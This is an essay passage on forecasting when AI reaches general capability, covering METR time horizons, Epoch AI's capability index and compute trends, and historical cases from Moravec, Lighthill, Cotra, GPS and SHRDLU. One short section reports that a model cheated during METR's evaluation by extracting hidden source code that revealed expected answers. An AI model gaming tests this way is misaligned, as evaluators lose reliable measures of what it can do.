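Once a forecaster has chosen a target *H*\*, the time until the trend reaches it is

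time = *D* × log₂(*H*\*/*H*₀)

If the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours would require a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. That would take 28 months at four months per doubling and 49 months at seven months per doubling. If the horizon is already 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal's figures suggest, reaching a work-year would take fewer than six doublings, or about 20 months.

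The date depends on the logarithm of the number of hours, so even large errors in the hours change it only modestly. If all the horizons were too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the forecast would slip by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. Raising the target tenfold, to ten work-years, adds 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. In the 16-hour example, switching between the two doubling times moves the date by 21 months, more than either of these changes does at the faster rate.

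### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI maintains a second measured series, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is rarely useful for long, because the best models eventually score too high on it to be distinguished from one another. This is called saturation, and Sarma and colleagues note that it often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release.

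The index gets around this by estimating how difficult the benchmarks are at the same time as it estimates how capable the models are. It gives each model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)))

A fitting procedure then finds the numbers that best match all the known scores. Two models can therefore get comparable values even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. The formula resembles METR's, but it uses AI scores rather than human completion times to estimate difficulty.

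Progress on the index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, at about the time the horizon began doubling faster. This is some reassurance that METR's choice of tasks didn't create the acceleration, but it isn't fully independent confirmation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures and notes that all three lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Another benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models (language models trained to produce a long intermediate text before answering).

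The index also has no natural unit. People can recognize what a horizon of 2,000 hours means, but nobody knows what index value would amount to AGI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem. None is an interval scale like degrees Celsius, where each additional degree is the same increase in temperature, so Lewis thinks there is no sound basis for claiming that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". This seems right about capability in general. It matters less for a forecast that a system will reach a particular horizon on a particular set of tasks, because we can check that forecast without an interval scale. The problem returns when someone treats the horizon as a measure of how close AGI is.

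### Where judgment comes back in

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much forecasters must assume beyond the data. Its model first predicts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is well short of AGI because it concerns only one kind of work. The forecasters originally used METR's series to predict it, which required them to choose a present doubling time, how the trend would bend, and how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

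In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) changed two of these choices in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They cited METR's enlarged suite, results for new models and further analysis of the existing ones, so this revision largely followed the measurements. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. Altogether, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

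Kokotajlo's cut to the required horizon is very close to what Simon did. In both cases, an expert saw an impressive program and concluded that the goal was nearer than he had thought. Kokotajlo may well be right, and he stated the change openly, so a reader can undo it. But no measurement showed that a one-year horizon was enough.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the approach had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend would be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last, and this disagreement could lead to vastly different predictions.

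If the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months, compared with 28 at a constant pace. If each takes 10% longer, they take 38. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whether it started at one minute or one week. The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this objection to the original *AI 2027* timelines model in 2025. On such a curve, the forecast depends mainly on the assumed acceleration and very little on the measured horizon.

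The evidence on acceleration is mixed. METR's test of different curves counts against it, because a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date, fit the data up to March 2025 much worse than a simple exponential. But Cotra gives a reason to expect that the horizon might eventually stop being a limit. People can't usefully divide the work of debugging one fault, but they can break a month-long software project into parts, and they almost always do so with projects that take years. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Her argument is plausible for software, but it is based on how human teams work, not on any measured acceleration in the trend.

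In August the authors added two other ways to predict an Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. The uplift method became their favorite. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

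The target is less uncertain for uplift than for horizons, but the starting point is more uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey of Anthropic's own staff, the average was 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 leads to an Automated Coder in about 13 months, and a starting uplift of 1.04 leads to one in about 44 months.

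All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues took as somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the numbers for each method. The three authors shared a model and data, but their August forecasts were far apart. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. In November, the project moved its forecasts earlier again, this time because of new evidence of faster progress at Anthropic.

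### Measuring beyond 16 hours

METR's series has also become hardest to interpret at the long horizons that matter most for short timelines. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The enlarged suite had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them, so the other 26 lengths were estimates. By Cotra's count, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Few tasks were left that could show where it fails, so the upper end of the interval for its time horizon reached 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated.

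New long tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Timing two people on every task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

In June 2026 cheating prevented a reliable measurement altogether. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same standard tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

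| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. Relying on the trend is reasonable in a safety evaluation, but a result that METR interpreted partly through the trend can't also count as new evidence that the trend is continuing.

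METR has since broadened its testing. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning. In November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks much longer than those in the original suite and more open-ended ones.

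### Do the horizons carry over to real work?

Most of METR's tasks are software, machine learning or cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has never presented them as a sample of all work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share METR's chart commonly imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

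The technologist and writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. Naam used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate 80% horizons for the companies' models on METR's tasks. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

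The gap in levels is less damaging to short timelines than it looks. A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew at the same rate as those on METR's tasks, they would be only about 20 months behind at four months per doubling. The slower growth on real work is more serious. If it continued, the lag would keep growing, and adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast. So far, the evidence for slower growth is a few months of data from one company.

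Naam also lists three objections from readers. The index may be a poor basis for estimating METR horizons. Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, may be well ahead of both companies. And some of the tasks may have been impossible, in which case even a perfect system would fail them and its 80% horizon would look too short. Impossible tasks would affect the measured level more than the growth, unless their share changed as employees became more ambitious.

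METR's own November results also show a gap between checkable tasks and work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. For these tasks, forecasters still have a few impressive or disappointing results and no long series to extrapolate, which puts them much closer to Simon's position.

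## Was weak hardware the cause, and is there enough computing power now?

Weak hardware is the easiest to measure of the possible causes of the early errors. A typical AI research computer of the 1960s carried out at most about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). The largest AI data center of mid-2026 could do about 700 trillion times as much. But people in the field disagreed at the time about whether slow computers were the problem. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked the necessary theory. Lighthill, whose 1973 report preceded the cuts in British funding, thought faster computers would hardly help.

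### From 102 weights to a data center

Bernard Widrow, the Stanford professor whose 1962 prediction Brooks later admitted overstating, built early neural networks. Training a neural network changes its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each input counts. By Brooks's account, Widrow's machine had six artificial neurons with 17 weights each, or 102 in all. After eight months, the builders found that a quarter of the weights were not adapting because of failed solder joints and other manufacturing faults, but the machine had learned to work around these faults. Widrow planned a successor with 1,500 weights. Brooks estimates that conversing with a computer in English took more than a billion times that number.

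Comparing computers with the brain is harder, because nobody knows exactly what the brain computes. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The one he trusts most starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

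He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough but not the minimum needed.

| Machine or brain | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| PDP-10, the standard AI research computer of the 1970s | Just under 10⁶ |
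| Deep Blue in 1997, when playing chess | Equivalent to 3 × 10¹² |
| Human brain, Moravec's 1998 estimate | 10¹⁴ |
| Human brain, Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ |
| Largest AI data center, mid-2026 | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the data center had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers use for training, so a single chip roughly matches Carlsmith's central estimate. The whole data center comes close even to the 10²¹ that he thought the brain was unlikely to exceed. Instructions and floating-point operations aren't quite the same, but the gaps here are so large that the difference hardly matters.

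Speed determines whether a computer could run a brain-sized program, but training one depends on the total number of operations. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as many. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, Grok 4's training still took five times the 30-year total. A PDP-10 would have needed about 16 trillion years to complete Grok 4's training.

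### Moravec's thirty frozen years

Moravec became convinced that computers were too slow while trying to make a robot see at Stanford in the 1970s. Moravec (1998) recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that each camera image had about a million points. The laboratory's computer took seconds to access every point and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision does far more every tenth of a second. Moravec's adviser, McCarthy, joked that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", as Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

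In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) extended the argument to the whole field. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at around 1 MIPS because researchers had used falling prices to buy more computers instead of faster ones. In the 1970s a laboratory shared a machine that cost about a million dollars. By the early 1980s a group could buy 1 MIPS for $100,000, and a few years later a researcher could have it on a desk for $10,000. The power behind each program started to rise only around 1990, when the price of 1 MIPS reached $1,000. It reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

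Programs soon began to read text in unusual typefaces after learning from examples, and robots drove long distances. In 1996 a theorem prover running for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The timing fits Moravec's explanation, but methods were changing too, so we can't tell from these successes how much of the improvement came from hardware.

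Chess is a better test because computer companies, wanting publicity, lent chess programmers their fastest machines while the rest of AI was stuck. If hardware was the bottleneck, chess programs should have kept improving, and they did. Moravec credits a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could examine. By his figures, Deep Blue needed about three million times the power of a 1-MIPS computer. Computing power was then doubling about every two years, so an increase of that size would take 43 years, and a forecaster starting in 1957 would have predicted 2000. Simon's prediction of a computer champion by 1967 was therefore hopeless on hardware grounds alone, though nobody in 1957 knew how much power the task required.

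The same kind of calculation supports Moravec on language. Even a small modern language model, with a billion weights, performs about two billion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A 1 MIPS computer would need more than half an hour per token. By Moravec's rule of thumb, a computer of that speed also had only about a megabyte of memory, roughly a thousandth of what the weights require. McCarthy could reply that a far more efficient program might have worked, but nobody has found one.

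### What happened to Moravec's dates

Moravec also used his estimates to predict when the necessary hardware would arrive, and he kept revising them:

| Year | Operations per second he thought necessary | When he expected them |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 10¹² | In as little as ten years, with a crash program |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | In a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, and in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
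| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | In a $1,000 home computer before 2030 |

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger by volume, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For instance, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changing light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use at least 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed, though they may use more than the task requires.

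The hardware forecasts turned out well. By 2004, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a supercomputer that exceeded 10¹³ operations per second for about $6 million, several years earlier than forecast. By 2020, a $10,000 graphics processor could reach 10¹⁴. But no humanlike intelligence appeared around 2010. Moravec had half expected this, writing in 1998 that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person, and that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. His robot forecasts are harder to defend, because he also projected that year that capable multipurpose robots would exist by 2010, and they did not.

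The difference between running a program and training one explains much of the gap. A computer performing 10¹³ operations per second could perhaps have run a humanlike program in 2010 if one had existed. Producing that program with a training run as large as Grok 4's would have taken the same computer 1.6 million years. This defends Moravec's diagnosis, but anyone can explain any failure in AI by saying that it needed more computing power. The diagnosis therefore needs independent evidence that more computing power makes AI systems more capable, and Lighthill had given a serious reason to doubt that it does.

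### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council had asked Lighthill, a distinguished expert on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's opinion of AI. He attributed much of the disappointment to researchers' failure to recognize the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a search program must examine as a problem gets larger. He thought this growth quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers.

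The arithmetic is on his side. If a chess player has about 30 options at each move, looking *d* moves ahead means examining 30^*d* sequences. A computer a million times faster can look further ahead by

log(1,000,000) / log(30) ≈ 4.1

That is about four more moves, or two by each player. A thousandfold improvement buys about two.

McCarthy answered in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Heuristics, in the field's usual sense, are ways to reduce it. Deep Blue shows how much they can help. It looked 14 moves ahead on average, counting each player's moves separately, and examined 200 million positions a second. With 30 possible moves at each turn, going through all 30¹⁴ sequences at that speed would take about 76,000 years. Chess programs avoid most of this work by abandoning a move once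 they find a reply that refutes it. In the ideal case, this reduces the number of positions to its square root, 30⁷, which Deep Blue could examine in just under two minutes.

So Lighthill was wrong to treat the combinatorial explosion as something researchers had overlooked, and McCarthy conceded only that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. McCarthy did misjudge chess. He thought a machine would probably not reach master-level play until programmers could give it general patterns like those human players recognize, but Deep Blue won mostly through speed.

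Lighthill's stronger argument was that programs succeeded only when their makers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one problem. McCarthy thought Lighthill had missed the point of the research, but agreed that representing knowledge of the world was very difficult and that automatic learning would have to wait for progress on it. Lighthill also judged, correctly, that it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems with large stores of knowledge in the twentieth century.

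Lighthill was wrong about learning from examples. He thought a machine could learn to recognize words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. But in 1992 the speech program Sphinx II handled several thousand words from arbitrary speakers. By Moravec's account, it had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University.

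### Why learning scales differently

Search programs use computing power to examine possibilities, while training uses it to process examples. Suppose a network had only Widrow's 102 weights, and each could take ten values. There would be 10¹⁰² possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so trying them all is out of the question. Modern training never does. For each batch of examples, it calculates how a small change in every weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a standard language model, the total cost is roughly

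*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. If developers double both the weights and the text, the cost rises fourfold. It does not grow exponentially.

This procedure doesn't guarantee the best possible weights, but in practice it finds good ones. It also doesn't eliminate the combinatorial explosion for a system that has to plan many steps ahead, but it helps by supplying the knowledge that Lighthill thought people would have to put in by hand. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned which moves were worth examining by playing about five million games of Go against itself.

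Learning has its own problem, diminishing returns. A scaling law is a measured regularity relating a model's error to its size, its training data and the computing power behind it. In terms of computing power alone, it has the form

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*L* is the average error in predicting the next token, and *E* is the part that no amount of training can remove, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The remaining term is the reducible error, where *A* is a constant that depends on the method and data, and the exponent α determines how quickly this error falls. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured an exponent of about 0.05 for language models, using a version of the law without *E*.

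With that exponent, a million times more computing power cuts the reducible error almost exactly in half (1,000,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.50). The table compares this with searching a chess tree without shortcuts. The last column uses Epoch AI's (2026) estimate that the computation behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

| Increase in computing power | Extra moves of search | Reducible error that remains | Time needed at fivefold growth a year |
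|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.7 | 89% | 1.4 years |
| A thousandfold | 2.0 | 71% | 4.3 years |
| A millionfold | 4.1 | 50% | 8.6 years |
| A billionfold | 6.1 | 35% | 12.9 years |

Both kinds of progress are slow, so the scaling law alone doesn't refute Lighthill's pessimism about hardware. It does make progress more predictable, and Sarma and colleagues count the regularity of scaling laws among the few forecasting inputs that carry real signal.

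A small drop in average error can also reflect an important new ability. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a model that learns to multiply correctly, or to keep track of a long argument, may lower the average only slightly. But no formula converts error into abilities, so nobody knows how low the error would have to be for AGI, just as nobody knows what score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would amount to it.

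### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, while at Open Philanthropy, Cotra made the most elaborate attempt to get a date out of computing power. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as AGI. Moravec had asked when hardware would match the brain. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to *train* a transformative system, and she used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation that would take:

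| Anchor | What she assumed training would require |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while growing to adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Neural network, in three versions | What scaling laws imply for a network with roughly the brain's power, depending on how long it must act before it gets feedback |
| Genome | Enough to train a network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes |
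| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP |

She gave each anchor a probability and then projected what developers could afford. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US economic output. Her median estimate was about 2050.

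The assumption about algorithms caused the largest error. When Cotra wrote, only one study had measured the speed of algorithmic progress, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. It found that the computing power required for image recognition halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, with the requirement halving every two and a half years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models. Over ten years, Cotra's rate reduces the requirement by a factor of 16, while Epoch AI's reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. Her spending assumption for the years after 2025 also looks too cautious now. Together with her hardware prices, it implied that the largest affordable training run would grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year, well below the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measures.

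Cotra was right that computing power would keep driving progress, and the scaling laws have mostly held. In 2022 she moved her median forecast to about 2040, and she attributed most of that change to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Some critics therefore suspect that she had originally chosen inputs that gave a respectable-sounding answer, though this is hard to test. Using the only available study was reasonable, but even the study's own figure would have made the forecast too slow if the later estimates are right.

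It is too early to score a median forecast of 2050, but the inputs that can be checked were too pessimistic about progress, the opposite of the mistake in the 1960s. The method still doesn't warrant much confidence, because its lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷ and one poorly measured number was enough to move the answer by many years. Central estimates from models of this kind are now in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues.

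### Does enough hardware produce the right software?

In her 2021 paper, Mitchell criticized the idea behind all these calculations, that researchers need only match the brain's computing capacity and then find the right software. She gave Carlsmith's estimate as an example. Finding that software might be the whole difficulty. If human intelligence also depends on having a body, as she argues, then the brain's operations per second are the wrong quantity to match.

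Carlsmith himself said that suitable software might be very hard to create. His reply to the general objection is that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write. An estimate of the computation needed for training therefore already includes part of the difficulty of creating the software. Moravec gave a biological reason to think training could produce much of that software. The human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so an adult brain must learn much of what it can do from experience.

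The reply is convincing for abilities that developers can train with plentiful data or automatic scoring. Where they have neither, more chips don't obviously help, and Mitchell's objection still applies. Even with plentiful data, the training method matters. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods. The leading companies now use much of their computing power for experiments to find better training methods. Hardware therefore also helps people look for the right software, which Moravec's comparison of speeds left out.

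### How much longer can computing power grow?

Fivefold growth a year can't last indefinitely, and several limits are already visible, including the supply of chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A further slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share each run uses doubles every year. Starting at 1%, that share would reach 100% in under seven years.

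Developers have also kept growth high by training for longer, which has contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake a very long run. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would drop from fivefold a year to about threefold, unless developers added chips faster.

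Electricity is a growing constraint but has not stopped construction. The largest data center of mid-2026 drew about 1.1 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares the world's AI power consumption, in the tens of gigawatts, to New York State's. The computing capacity of the largest site has still doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

Money may run short sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and three more years of that growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year, which no company could plausibly pay. As of June, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their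 operating cash flow during the third quarter. They would then have to draw on reserves or outside finance.

Human writing is finite too. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. A scaling law that separates the model's weights from its data shows why this matters:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

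The constants *B* and β describe how the error falls as the data grows, just as *A* and α do for the number of weights. If *D* stops growing, a larger *N* can never bring the error below *E* + *B*/*D*^β. In mathematics and programming, developers have a way around this limit because they can generate more training data by having models attempt problems with checkable answers. This works less well where only human judgment can tell a good answer from a bad one.

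None of these limits looks likely to stop growth immediately. Epoch AI judged in November 2026 that the trends in training computation, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". That helps the case for short timelines, because the next few years should bring more computing power than any earlier period. It also makes the forecasts depend more on those years. If spending then stopped growing, computing power would increase only as chips got cheaper. With prices halving every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the next millionfold increase would take about 50 years instead of fewer than nine.

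## Are benchmarks the toy domains of today?

More computing power has brought AI systems higher scores, but high scores would not have kept a forecaster in the 1960s from being wrong, because the early programs often did well in toy domains and failed outside them. Skeptics suspect that benchmarks are toy domains too, in which case a model could master them all and still be far from AGI. They are right about many benchmarks. But their suspicion is harder to reconcile with how models now perform on paid work, and harder still with the mathematical problems models solved in 2026.

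### What people gave the General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon began building the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Their 1959 paper, *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, explained its main method, means-ends analysis, with the example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and wants is distance. A car reduces distance, but this car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can phone the shop. At each step the parent finds a difference, looks for something that reduces it, and treats any obstacle as a smaller problem of the same kind.

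GPS could work on any problem that people described as objects and operators that turn one object into another. In logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are 12 rules for rewriting them. One published example starts from R·(−P ⊃ Q), which means "R, and if not P then Q", and has to reach (Q ∨ P)·R. GPS compared the two formulas and found R on the wrong side, so it applied a rule that swaps the sides. The next difference was an "if–then" where the goal had an "or". GPS rejected one rule and found another that turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". It then swapped P and Q to finish the proof.

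The same method proved a trigonometric identity using 33 goals and subgoals. It also solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where missionaries are present. A later version handled 11 kinds of problem. Newell and colleagues called the program general because its problem-solving methods stayed the same across subjects.

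But people had to supply everything specific to the subject. For logic, they gave GPS the rules, the possible kinds of difference between two formulas, a ranking of those differences by importance, and a table showing which rules affect which differences. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, reports that the general core of one version took up roughly 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic material 2,100 and the river puzzle 900. That version could handle only those two subjects, and adding a third required new routines.

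The person who wrote down the river puzzle had already removed most of the difficulty by deciding what mattered. The first bank can hold zero to three missionaries and zero to three cannibals, and the boat can be on either side, which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 arrangements. Only 20 of them obey the rule, so a program could find the solution by trying every route, without any insight. A traveler at an actual river would have to notice that the boat matters and the color of its oars doesn't, check the boat for leaks, and ask whether there is a bridge.

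### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT around 1970. A person typed English sentences, and the program replied and moved a simulated robot arm over a table of blocks, pyramids and a box. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd 1973) includes a long sample conversation. When asked to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, SHRDLU worked out what "one" and "it" referred to. It used its record of goals to explain why it had moved a block. After the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it built one.

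Winograd had a good reason to keep his program's world small. Understanding language depends on knowing about the things people discuss. If someone says that Sam and Bill hoped to treat the girls to a film but "they" had no money, "they" means Sam and Bill, because whoever invites usually pays. Nobody could give a program all the knowledge of this kind that a person has, so Winograd picked "a tiny bit of the world" and gave the program deep knowledge of that.

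SHRDLU relied on its small world to resolve ambiguous commands. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings, depending on whether the pyramid is already on a block. SHRDLU searched its database for a blue pyramid standing on a block, found none, and so treated the block in the box as the destination. This worked only because the database listed every object and its position and was never wrong. When the user claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, SHRDLU could even correct the number to four. Because the blocks were simulated, it couldn't misread a camera image or drop a real block. If the user typed a word that wasn't in its dictionary, it interrupted to say so.

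Winograd was frank about SHRDLU's limits. In the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke," "it" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, but the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. To tell which, a listener has to know what toolboxes and polish are for, that broken bottles spill, and what the speaker is trying to do. No database of facts like SHRDLU's will ever be complete enough for such conversations, so enlarging it would not have made the program general. Winograd also warned that a program's output can be deceptive, because its author may have chosen a problem that a special-purpose trick can solve. He was referring to two earlier programs, but critics later said much the same about SHRDLU.

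### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) raised the general objection several years before SHRDLU, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND. He found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation: dramatic early success on simple tasks, or poor work on hard ones, followed by diminishing returns. The editors of a well-known AI anthology had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, somebody climbing a tree for the first time would already be on the way to the moon.

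Showing that the early results were genuine does not refute Dreyfus's objection, because he questioned whether the remaining work would be like the work already done. For machine translation, he quoted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said that researchers had solved many problems quickly and so thought a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. The share of problems solved would therefore have been a very misleading measure of how close they were to a working system.

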